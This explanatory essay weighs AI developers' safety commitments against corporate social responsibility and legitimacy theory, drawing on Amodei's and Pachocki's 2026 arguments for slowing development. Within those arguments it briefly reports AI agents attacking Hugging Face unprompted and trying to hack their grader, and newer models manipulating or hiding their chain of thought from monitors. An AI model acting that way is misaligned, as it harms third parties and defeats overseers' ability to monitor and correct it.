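# AI Safety Commitments: Corporate Responsibility or a Contested Choice of Priorities

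## What would make an AI company's safety commitment legitimate?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. They make safety commitments, which are public promises to take steps to keep their models from causing serious harm. Many developers gather these promises into a safety framework, a set of published rules for testing models and adding safeguards as the models grow more dangerous. Federal oversight in the United States was still largely voluntary at the end of 2026, so the companies choose much of what they promise.

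Safety commitments cover several measures, and each involves a trade-off. In testing, staff and outside experts try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model before customers get it, which takes skilled people and delays revenue from a finished product by some weeks. Safeguards limit what a released model will do. A filter that blocks questions about growing dangerous viruses will also block some biologists with legitimate questions, who may take their business elsewhere. Delaying a release loses the developer sales and perhaps its lead over rivals, and would-be users go without the model's help. Safety research, the study of how to make models less dangerous, occupies people who could have been making models more powerful. Monitoring for misuse after release adds computation to every conversation and intrudes somewhat on users' privacy.

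Much of this cost is for compute, meaning chips and the processing time they provide, which is scarce. A developer mainly uses compute to run its existing models for customers, which brings in revenue, to do capability research, which makes later models more powerful, and to do safety research. An hour of chip time can go to only one of these uses. Buying more chips helps, but the money has to come from customers or investors. The categories overlap somewhat, since work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. Still, someone in the company has to decide how to divide the compute, and that decision affects people outside the company.

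### What companies owe to society

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) means that companies take on duties to society beyond making a profit and obeying the law. The American economist Howard Bowen gave the idea its modern form in *Social Responsibilities of the Businessman* (1953). He argued that because the decisions of the few hundred largest American firms affected most citizens' lives, their managers were obliged to choose policies that fitted society's aims and values. In 1960 the management scholar Keith Davis argued that businessmen's responsibilities should be in proportion to their social power.

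Archie Carroll, another management scholar, divided corporate responsibility into four layers in 1979 and drew them as a pyramid in 1991. The base is making a profit, because a bankrupt firm can do nothing for anyone, and the next layer is obeying the law. Society requires both. It also expects ethical conduct that the law does not require, and it hopes for philanthropy, though people do not usually call a firm unethical for giving little. Carroll meant the layers to apply all at once, and he tied their content to what a society expects at a particular time.

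A safety commitment could belong to any of these layers, and how binding it is depends on which. If testing before release is philanthropy, a developer that stops testing has only become less generous. If testing is an ethical duty, the same developer has done wrong, even if it has broken no law. Once a legislature writes the duty into law, a regulator can impose a fine. If large customers refuse to buy untested models, testing is an ordinary part of doing business.

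The order of the layers is also open to dispute. In 1985, Carroll and two colleagues reported that 241 executives gave the most weight to economic responsibility (3.5), followed by legal (2.54), ethical (2.22) and philanthropic (1.30) responsibility. Baden (2016), in *A reconstruction of Carroll's pyramid of corporate social responsibility*, objected that the pyramid reflects a business-centred view in which profit takes precedence over law and ethics. Her survey of 400 people from inside and outside business produced a different ranking. The two surveys are three decades apart and hardly comparable, but they suggest that the ranking depends on whom one asks, which is awkward for a company that ranks its duties by itself.

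Carroll's scheme also leaves open whose interests managers should serve. Shareholder primacy is the view that they should run the firm in the best interests of its shareholders, which most people take to mean making shareholders as wealthy as possible. Its main rival is stakeholder theory, which the management scholar R. Edward Freeman put forward in the 1980s. On this view, managers should balance the interests of all stakeholders, whom Freeman defined as any groups or individuals who can affect or are affected by the firm's pursuit of its goals.

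The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* entry points out that workers get wages and customers get products under both shareholder and stakeholder theory. Their proponents disagree only about the residual, the money left over after the firm has met its contracts. Voluntary safety spending looks much like a use of the residual, to the extent that no contract requires it.

Milton Friedman, the economist most closely associated with shareholder primacy, argued in 1970 that shareholders own the firm and hire managers on condition that the managers serve them. Critics reply that shareholders own only stock, and that managers make no such promise. The more common defence of shareholder primacy is that it is efficient, because a manager with a single measurable goal has less room for self-dealing than one who can describe any decision as a balance of interests. Some philosophers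 answer that people should be free to pursue economic projects they care about, even when another project would pay better.

Stakeholder theorists have not given a clear reason for where they draw the line on who counts as a stakeholder, and it is hard to say what "balance" means beyond not always putting shareholders first. The first problem is severe for an AI developer because a model used worldwide could affect almost anyone.

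The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, describes both views as subject to the requirements of morality, so neither lets managers do whatever it takes to reach their goal. This seems to be the most useful point in the debate for thinking about AI. If releasing an untested model would wrongfully endanger strangers, even a manager devoted to shareholders must hold it back. Some safety spending may therefore be morally required, though people will disagree about how much, and only the spending beyond that is a choice about what to do with spare money.

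### Two senses of legitimacy

Whether people accept a company's conduct as proper is a separate question from whether it has met its duties. The sociologist Mark Suchman gave the standard account of this acceptance in 1995, defining legitimacy as a general perception that what an organisation does is desirable, proper or appropriate by the standards of the society around it. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a chapter that Suchman co-wrote, shortens this to an organisation's "perceived appropriateness" to a social system. This perceived legitimacy is a fact about an audience, and researchers can measure it with surveys or press reports.

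Suchman distinguished three kinds of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's interests. For example, a hospital approves of a developer's testing because a tested model is less likely to get the hospital sued. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement that the conduct is right. Someone who will never use a model may approve when its developer lets outside testers publish unwelcome results. Cognitive legitimacy exists when people take an arrangement for granted and so don't judge it. If companies published their own safety reports with every new model for years, the public might stop wondering whether companies should examine the products they sell.

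Companies have good reasons to want all these kinds of acceptance. Deephouse and colleagues review evidence that it helps organisations survive, eases their access to markets and resources, and spares them questions about how they operate. They also note that firms have used CSR to gain it. They describe two ways of doing so. Symbolic management changes what an organisation's acts appear to mean, while substantive management changes its goals, structures or practices. A new page of safety principles on a website would be symbolic, and moving chips from capability research to safety research would be substantive. Either might win the public over, so a developer's good reputation for safety is weak evidence of what it has given up.

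The same chapter separates challenges to an organisation's performance from challenges to its values. A critic may say that a developer's tests miss real dangers, or that no private company should be building such models in the first place. Better tests would answer the first criticism but do little to address the second.

Normative legitimacy concerns whether an organisation's authority or conduct deserves acceptance, whatever people think of it. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) illustrates this distinction with the World Trade Organization. People who argue about whether the WTO is legitimate are usually arguing about whether it has the right to rule, not about how many others believe in it. The comparison applies only partly to an AI developer, which does not issue binding rules as the WTO does to its members. But a developer does decide how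 much risk strangers will run, and one can ask what entitles it to do so.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that some philosophers judge a decision's legitimacy by the procedure behind it, and others at least partly by its results. John Locke held that political authority depends on the consent of those under it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. A developer that understands its models far better than anyone else could perhaps meet something like Raz's standard while plainly lacking the consent Locke required.

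The political theorist David Beetham connected belief and justification. He argued that a power relationship is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, not merely when people believe in it. On this view, a developer would have to justify its choices in terms of what the public values, and a favourable opinion poll would not be enough.

### One decision, two framings

Suppose a developer has finished a new model. Its testers think the safeguards will probably hold, but they would like six more months to make sure. The company can wait or release the model now. Either choice leaves some people better off and others worse off.

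| | Delay by six months | Release now |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and shareholders | Lose half a year of sales and perhaps ground to rivals; lower their risk of a ruinous accident | Earn at once; carry a higher risk of lawsuits and lost trust |
| People who would use the model | Wait for its help, which for some patients or small firms may matter a great deal | Get the help sooner, along with more of the model's faults |
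| People who would never use it | Run less risk from other people's misuse | Run more risk, for little or nothing in return |
| Rival developers | Pick up customers | Face a stronger competitor and more pressure to hurry |
| The developer's safety researchers | Gain time and compute | See both go to other work |

Public-benefit framing presents safety spending as serving an interest that everyone shares. Nobody in the table wants a disaster, shareholders included, and on this framing the company's task is mainly to work out which option is better overall. A simple version of the sum runs as follows. Let p₀ be the chance of a serious accident if the company releases now, p₁ the chance after six months of further work, L the harm such an accident would do, and B the total benefit that everyone forgoes by waiting. Delay is better overall if

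(p₀ − p₁) × L > B.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that six months of extra work cuts the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.4%, and that the delay costs the world $1 billion. If an accident would do $100 billion of harm, the delay prevents an expected $0.6 billion of harm and is not worth it. If an accident would do $500 billion of harm, the delay prevents an expected $3 billion and is well worth it. The break-even point is about $167 billion, and nobody is likely to know the harm that precisely. Someone who adopts this framing will therefore ask how dangerous the model is, how much six months of work would help, and whether the company has competent people making the estimates.

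Allocation framing presents the same spending as a choice among competing uses of resources, one that creates winners and losers and on which people can reasonably disagree. The inequality doesn't account for who bears each loss. It adds a patient's lost treatment to a shareholder's lost profit, then weighs the total against a risk to bystanders, as though one person bore them all. A company can therefore pass the test by delaying a release and leave the patient worse off without compensation, or by going ahead and leave the bystander exposed. So someone who adopts this framing asks whose losses were included in B and how they were weighted, who chose the value of L, and whether the people who stand to lose had any say.

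Critics also object that the general interest is too vague a standard to bind a company, which could cite it to justify a release as easily as a delay. Following Friedman, they add that nobody elected executives to pursue public goals.

Other companies' behaviour complicates both sets of questions. If a rival releases an equally risky model two months into a six-month delay, the delay protects bystanders for only two months, but the cautious developer still loses its sales.

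The two framings are more compatible than the people who use them tend to allow, because a shared goal leaves open how much to spend on it. Buchanan and Keohane make a parallel point about institutions. For a rule about which side of the road to drive on, agreement that there should be a rule is nearly enough, since hardly anyone cares which side it is. With trade or pollution, everyone may prefer some institution to none and still disagree about which one to support, and people care whether a scheme that gives them all cleaner air also shares the costs fairly. Safety spending resembles the pollution case. Everybody might agree that a developer which devotes none of its compute to safety research is reckless, yet one person might want it to devote 5% of its total compute and another 30%. The public-benefit framing is right about the agreement but does not help much in choosing between the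 two figures.

The allocation framing is limited because a decision can be legitimate even when some people lose from it. Fire codes raise the cost of housing, yet few people conclude that cities should not enforce them. Buchanan and Keohane argue that legitimacy has to be a less demanding standard than full justice, because people who support only the arrangement they think best will end up with none. By this reasoning, a safety commitment could deserve support from people who would have chosen a different amount. Buchanan and Keohane also require a legitimate institution to be open to outside criticism and able to revise its goals in response. The developer with the finished model would therefore have to publish enough of its estimates and spending for patients, bystanders and rivals to contest the six months, and be prepared to change the date if their arguments are good.

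## How do AI developers justify what they spend on safety?

AI developers give their reasons for spending on safety in charters, blog posts and essays by their leaders, but they rarely publish the estimates that would let outsiders contest a release date. Most of the reasons fall into five types. Companies often combine them, but they differ in who benefits and in how much spending they would justify.

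### Five reasons

The broadest reason AI developers give is that safety work benefits humanity. OpenAI writes in its charter that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", a line that De, Lima and Zou (2026) quote in *What is Safety?*, a study of how AI companies write about safety. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests first, but humanity cannot take OpenAI to court, so the phrase is presumably a statement of intent. In July 2026, responding to an open letter from AI companies' staff, OpenAI said that its mission was about how to "ensure increasingly powerful AI benefits everyone" (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

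Companies also say they are trying to prevent a catastrophe. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage that "will test who we are as a species". The news site Semafor summarised the disasters he thought plausible as AI seizing power for itself, autocratic states using it for repression, and individuals making biological weapons. People can accept this reason without expecting much good from AI, because an engineered epidemic could kill even those who never use it.

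Another justification is customer trust. OpenAI tells business customers that "we don't train our models on your organization's data by default", and has written that more than a hundred million users "rely on the work of our safety teams". Safety is part of the product here, and Suchman called the kind of approval it earns pragmatic. This justification covers only the safety work that customers care about. A bank may pay extra for a model that keeps its records private but not for one that is less useful to terrorists.

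Amodei puts much weight on setting an example for rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top", in which responsible practices spread because other companies want the staff and customers that those practices attract. He asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in it. If he is right, Anthropic's safety spending also improves safety somewhat at OpenAI and Google, so Anthropic should spend more than the risks of its own models alone would warrant. His claim is hard to check because, as the blog essay *Two Anthropics* points out, large developers under similar pressure from regulators may have adopted similar practices anyway.

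The remaining reason is geopolitical. Amodei writes, "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as one reason for not stopping altogether. Safety matters on this view because democracies have to stay ahead without causing the disaster themselves. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposals an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei could reply that people living under authoritarian governments would suffer most from those governments' use of powerful AI. Still, a justification that requires China to come second does not obviously appeal to an interest everyone shares.

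Setting an example and keeping democracies ahead both require a developer to stay at or near the front of the field, which takes capability research. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". OpenAI similarly writes in its charter that advocating safety would not be enough and that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. A developer could therefore cite these reasons to justify spending on capabilities as well as on safety, and to move scarce chips toward either.

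### Amodei's argument for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that investing in safety was no longer enough and that developers also had to slow down. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to safeguard their models and align them (get them to act as people intend), and that outside evaluators would confirm they had. It does not mean halting training. His argument can be set out in six premises.

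1. AI could do enormous good, perhaps curing most major diseases within five to ten years. Everyone shares this interest. Amodei also admits a cost here, because not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits". His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.
2. AI also brings serious risks, including loss of control over the systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, and commercial competition can make them worse. Amodei is again appealing to everyone's interest.
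3. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has advanced drastically faster, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.
4. Existing systems already misbehave badly. That summer, a group of OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI development, though nobody had asked them to. They also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
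5. Extra time would now be useful. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, models were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers. Today's models can, and an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.
6. If developers slow down together, they can have that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the United States' lead in AI. Here Amodei denies a cost that readers might expect.

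He concludes that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and proposes three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Because laws take time to pass, he wanted companies to begin setting standards voluntarily (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He ends by returning to the shared interest, writing that the measures will not be easy but "we owe it to humanity to try" (quoted in Devor, *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*).

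The case for slowing down depends largely on the claim that extra time would be useful. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, Amodei would use it for more careful operations, alignment research, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing. These uses sound sensible, but how much they would reduce the risk depends on how hard the problems are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. People who think alignment will take decades to solve would expect little from a year or two, while those who think ordinary engineering will solve it may not see why developers need to slow down.

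The dollar figure supports the argument less than it seems to. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a year's delay cut the chance of a $300 billion attack by ten percentage points, preventing an expected $30 billion of harm. But someone who expects AI to cure most major diseases within a decade should probably value getting those cures a year sooner at far more than that. Amodei does say the possible damage would keep growing as AI became more powerful, and his case rests on those larger harms, which are also the hardest to estimate.

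Amodei's claim about commercial advantage is true in the sense that if Anthropic and OpenAI slow down equally, neither loses ground to the other. Patients waiting for a treatment would still lose from the delay. So would firms that want to enter the market, which is why The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* (2026) objects that pacing would entrench the companies already at the top. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, which exists partly to protect customers from such agreements, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that he wants a waiver. It also points out that he asks the United States to slow down while widening its lead over China through chip controls and tighter security.

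### Pachocki's argument about confidence

A few days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had reached a similar conclusion through a different argument in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026).

1. AI becomes more intelligent as developers use more compute. OpenAI's internal results give Pachocki a strong expectation that this progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.
2. Developers grow AI more than they design it. They have no satisfactory theory of how a model will carry the values it learned in training into new situations.
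3. They therefore have to check by observation. OpenAI relies mainly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and this is becoming less dependable. Newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any of it down.
4. The world needs powerful AI to defend against other people's AI, for instance by securing computer systems. Pachocki calls this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. It is an appeal to a shared interest and also an admission that slowing down has a cost, since defenders would have to wait for better tools.
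5. Even so, confidence in safety has to limit the scaling of AI. Everyone shares an interest in keeping humans in control of the future, and no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer".

He concludes that developers should slow down voluntarily until shared safety standards are in place, and that auditors, government agencies or international bodies should enforce those standards. He also concludes that governments should make international coordination a top priority, and says that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.

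Developers can argue for safety spending without putting a price on disaster. Amodei's reasoning fits fairly well into the inequality from the previous section, in which a company weighs the harm a delay prevents against the benefits it postpones. Pachocki proposes something closer to a threshold, under which a developer may not go further until it is confident enough. A developer can use this rule even when nobody can estimate the harm. But somebody still has to decide how much confidence is enough, and a stricter threshold makes patients and defenders wait longer. That choice involves the same trade-off between preventing harm and postponing benefits, which is easier to miss because the rule doesn't mention money.

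Pachocki believes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research with more focus, but says that it does not prioritise this because recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research seem more urgent. He also says that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier, though he does not think that greatly accelerating the field is the right thing for researchers to do collectively. Over the same holiday weekend, OpenAI published an account of how it was using AI to speed up its own research, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

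AI developers that call for a slowdown but keep racing may be in a prisoner's dilemma rather than being hypocritical. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the developers in July, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow AI development. If this is correct, a company can sincerely want a slowdown and still have reason not to go first. But a company that didn't want a slowdown would give the same explanation, so we can't use it to determine which companies are sincere.

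### What researchers found in the companies' documents

De and colleagues examined a broader sample of what companies write about safety than executives' essays, which are selective. They chose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because their chatbots are popular, and searched each company's website for seven words, including "safety", "harm", "trust" and "accountability". Of the 75 documents they had collected by July 2025, 25 from each company, 38 were updates on policies and safety measures, 28 were opinion pieces and 9 were guidance or research.

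The researchers used critical discourse analysis, a method for studying how language creates and justifies power. Two of them read samples and agreed on codes (labels for passages) such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations". One of the two then coded the whole collection. The researchers also added codes for rhetorical strategies, such as "Cautious Innovation", and then compared the documents to find patterns and omissions.

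De and colleagues' main finding is that the companies' documents gave developers, users, governments and civil society a part in keeping AI safe but did not make clear who would answer for an actual harm. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability rules, and Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible". The companies invited others to collaborate but kept the power to set priorities. They also presented safety as a continuous process that they could not complete before release, which De and colleagues argue gave them leeway when something went wrong.

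De and colleagues acknowledge that the study covers only public documents from three companies, that other researchers might read the same passages differently, and that the findings do not generalise. Some of the vagueness may also come from the type of document, since a company is unlikely to volunteer to pay damages on its blog. The collection ends more than a year before Amodei and Pachocki called for binding rules, which fits poorly with the idea that companies are trying to avoid regulation, although it is unclear whether the rules they want would constrain their companies much.

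Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, studied one company over a longer period. They collected 454 documents that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote between December 2015 and July 2025, consisting of 424 web articles and 30 research publications that mentioned ethics. They counted words belonging to 75 concepts, used software to group related phrases into topics, and read the passages on ethics.

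Only 16 of the web articles (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. These words appeared most often in 2024, with 7 mentions, compared with 386 for "risk" and 687 for "safe" and "safety". The article that used them most announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included "ethics". OpenAI tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 mentioned ethics in the text. Ethics words were more common in academic publications, appearing in 31 of the 180 that the researchers checked (17.2%). Two of the three publications that used them most had outside co-authors.

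Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a narrower, more technical idea of safety, at the expense of questions about society and justice. They also report significant ethics washing. The first conclusion seems reasonable, although raw yearly word counts rise when a company publishes more, and they can mislead when a word has a technical meaning. "Policy", for example, reached 143 mentions in 2017, mostly because it is a term in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by reward. The researchers caught this by checking the surrounding phrases. Their second conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they did not compare OpenAI's words with its conduct, a comparison they recommend for future research.

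### Ethics washing

Ethics washing means using ethical or safety language to gain reputation or avoid regulation without accepting real constraints. Wilfley and colleagues, drawing on earlier scholarship, describe a firm whose ethics consists of values pages and statements of principle, while product plans, release dates and partnerships drive its decisions. In Deephouse and colleagues' terms, such a firm manages its legitimacy only symbolically. To prove ethics washing, a critic has to show that the company would have acted much the same if it had never published the statements, and the company's documents alone cannot show this.

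Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, makes a more careful criticism. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that his concern comes second to commerce, since he was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public, and that all his proposals happen to benefit Anthropic. In his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". Amodei could answer that, on his theory, a richer Anthropic has more influence over its rivals. But that answer would excuse almost any commercial decision, so it should not reassure anyone not already persuaded.

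Karpf is also sceptical of the outside evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors have influence only because a government can punish the bank. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, arguing that if they earn as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money will come from people invested in its success, and if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. By November, according to Amodei, evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He had therefore done more than talk, but their arrival does not answer Karpf's objection that they lack power.

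Defenders of the companies can reply that motives are usually mixed, and Pachocki gives an example. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users. Pachocki says this was mainly to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring, since pressure to make it presentable might teach a model to conceal things. He acknowledges in a footnote that OpenAI also wanted to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's output, but this commercial motive does not disprove the safety one.

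Another reply is that a profitable safeguard still protects people. A filter that stops a model from explaining how to grow a dangerous virus works equally well if the company installed it to please insurers. This seems right, though incomplete, and it means critics should judge safeguards mainly by their effects. Motives still matter because they help predict what a company will do when protection is no longer profitable. A developer that tests models only because customers demand it has no reason to test for harms to people who are not its customers.

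Finally, staff and critics can hold a company to what it says in public. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, then asks why an industry in that position should regulate itself. De and colleagues record that Anthropic has compared its evaluations to the inspection of nuclear power stations and the flight testing of aircraft. A critic can accept the comparison and ask for an inspector with legal powers. Specific promises are much more useful for this purpose than broad ones. It would be much harder to show that OpenAI had breached its duty to humanity than that Anthropic had broken its promise of employee-like access, because an employee could point to a document that Anthropic had refused to give the evaluators.

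## Is the general interest too vague a standard to bind a company?

Long before AI companies existed, critics of corporate social responsibility argued that a duty to serve the general interest gives managers more power without giving anyone else a way to show that managers have misused it.

### Levitt and Jensen on managers' power

Theodore Levitt, an economist who later edited the *Harvard Business Review*, published an early attack on CSR there in 1958, *The Dangers of Social Responsibility*. He argued that a company that takes charge of its workers' welfare and its community's needs gains influence over both, and he expected it to use that influence for its own narrow ends. He feared a new feudalism in which corporations looked after every part of people's lives. To prevent this, he wanted government, unions and business to keep to their own jobs so that none could dominate the others.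 Business's only duties would be to deal honestly with people and to seek material gain. Levitt thought that executives had begun talking about responsibility to fend off attacks on big business, but that many had since come to mean it.

Levitt's argument fits AI developers well in one respect. A developer that decides which biologists may ask about dangerous viruses is making a decision that people would normally expect a public authority to make. But Levitt also assumed that government would do the work that business left alone. If a developer removed its filter on the grounds that public safety was not its job, and no agency required one, nobody would be doing that job.

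The financial economist Michael Jensen was more concerned with accountability. In a 2001 article on corporate objectives, he argued that nobody can maximise two quantities at once unless they always rise and fall together. If a board tells a manager to serve several ends without saying how to weigh them against each other, the manager has no objective and the board has no basis for judging the results.

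Suppose a board tells its chief executive to increase both profit and safety. In the first year the company earns $10 billion and its models pass 60 of 100 safety tests. In the second year it earns $14 billion and they pass 50. Let w be the value, in billions of dollars, of passing one more test. The second year was better than the first if

4 − 10w > 0,

which means that w is below 0.4, or $400 million a test. The board never chose w, so the chief executive can choose it afterwards, picking a low value to defend the second year. If the two years had come in the opposite order, a high value would have done just as well. The only result that no value of w can excuse is one that is worse on both counts, and every goal the board adds makes such a result less likely.

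Jensen's remedy was to give managers one objective, the long-run market value of the whole firm. He thought they should treat customers, staff and neighbours well to the extent that this raises the firm's value. He accepted that the rule fails when a firm harms outsiders, and left governments to correct that. This exception is very large for AI. If a company worth $1 trillion causes an accident that does $5 trillion of harm, its shareholders can lose at most $1 trillion, so a manager who maximises its value has no reason to count the other $4 trillion. Jensen's objective is clearer than "benefit humanity", but it leaves out most of the harm that safety commitments are meant to prevent.

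### One duty, two safety shares

The vagueness matters most when a company decides how much to spend on safety. Imagine two developers that have both promised in their charters to benefit humanity. One gives 2% of its compute to safety and the other gives 30%. Suppose that going from 2% to 30% would postpone benefits worth $50 billion, and that the catastrophe both companies fear would cost $10 trillion. The higher share is then better for humanity if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point.

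Nobody can measure the reduction that precisely. An executive who thinks the extra compute would cut the risk by 0.1 points expects it to prevent $10 billion of harm, and will sincerely choose 2%. Another who thinks it would cut the risk by 2 points expects it to prevent $200 billion, and will also sincerely choose 30%. A critic could prove that either had broken the promise only by showing that no reasonable person could hold that executive's belief about the risk.

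The same difficulty arises when a single company changes course. If a developer cut safety work from 30% of its total compute to 2%, an outsider relying only on its charter could not tell whether the directors had abandoned the company's purpose or revised their estimates. A promise to spend at least 20% of total compute on safety would remove this difficulty, provided the company had also defined which work counts as safety.

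A company might have good reasons not to make that promise. Perhaps 10% will turn out to be plenty, or the most useful safety work will need skilled people more than chips. A broad purpose lets directors respond to what they learn, and it still excludes some conduct. A developer that deliberately sold terrorists help with biological weapons would be in breach on any estimate of the risks. But the choices people argue about are well within what the purpose allows.

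Anthropic has changed the wording of its purpose at least once. Willison (2026) quotes the company's first charter, from 2021, which committed it to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The current purpose is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". The new wording may put more emphasis on the distant future, but it is hard to think of a model release or a research budget that only one version would permit.

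### What the Business Roundtable's signatories did

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement on the purpose of a corporation. More than 180 chief executives signed it, committing to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The statement assigned no weights to these groups' interests and set no targets.

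In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), the Harvard legal scholars Bebchuk and Tallarita examined whether the signatories meant to change anything by asking the companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that replied, 47 had not put it to their boards, which would normally decide on a major change of purpose. In a passage reproduced in *BRT's Stakeholder Capitalism* (2020), Bebchuk and Tallarita write that the most plausible explanation is that the chief executives did not see the statement as a commitment to treat stakeholders very differently. About 70% of the American signatories were also incorporated in Delaware, where the chief justice, Leo Strine, had written in 2015 that directors must make stockholder welfare "their sole end".

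Bebchuk and Tallarita then read the governance guidelines of almost 100 signatories that had updated them by the end of 2020. In *'Stakeholder Capitalism' a Sham?*, Stuttaford quotes their finding that the companies generally added nothing that raised the status of stakeholders, and that most reaffirmed principles that put shareholders first. No company linked its directors' pay to stakeholders' interests. Stuttaford welcomed the findings because he wants companies to serve their shareholders.

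This is good evidence that the signatories didn't change their formal rules, but weaker evidence about how they treated people, because a firm can raise wages or make its products safer without changing its governance guidelines. Some chief executives may have signed because they believed they already served all these groups. If so, they were sincere, but signing didn't commit them to anything new.

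Bebchuk and Tallarita have other evidence that is harder to explain away. Many American states let directors consider employees and communities when they sell a company. In more than a hundred sales to private equity firms under such laws, however, directors negotiated gains for shareholders, and often for executives and themselves, but very little protection for anyone else.

*The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* concludes that promises of this kind fail to help and also do harm. It argues that they make managers less accountable to shareholders without making them accountable to anyone else, and raise false hopes that "would impede or delay reforms" giving stakeholders real legal protection. The law firm Wachtell Lipton, which advises many corporate boards, rejected this argument in a March 2020 memo, *Professor Bebchuk's Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance*. The memo repeats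 the firm's view that companies urgently need to abandon shareholder primacy for stakeholder governance.

The claim about delayed reform is a political prediction that evidence about boards and guidelines cannot confirm. AI developers don't fit it neatly, because Amodei and Pachocki asked for binding rules in the same essays that made their voluntary promises. Bebchuk and Tallarita's explanation of why directors neglect stakeholders applies more easily to AI developers. Directors respond to the people who can replace them, pay them or sue them, and a statement of purpose doesn't change who those people are.

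### Can a broad duty gain content?

Freeman, the founder of stakeholder theory, rejects Jensen's assumption that a manager must maximise something. He sees a business as a joint project of customers, employees, suppliers, investors and communities, and management as the search for arrangements that serve several of them at once. When their interests conflict, he thinks managers should make the trade-off and then look for ways to improve it for every side.

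A developer can sometimes help one group without harming another. If its filter blocks questions from vaccine researchers along with those from would-be poisoners, a more accurate filter helps the researchers without reducing public safety. But building that filter takes staff and chips that could have gone to other work, and the company has to divide this quarter's compute using the tools it already has. Freeman's advice is sensible for a manager who wants to behave well, but less helpful to an outsider who suspects that the manager is not trying.

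Stakeholder theorists can also reply that Jensen's own standard, the firm's long-run value, is vague. A chief executive can defend either a six-month delay or an immediate release as protecting that value, because nobody observes the long run in time to check. This seems right, but Jensen's standard is still the less vague of the two. A share price gives investors an imperfect estimate of a firm's long-run value every day, and there is no comparable estimate of benefit to humanity.

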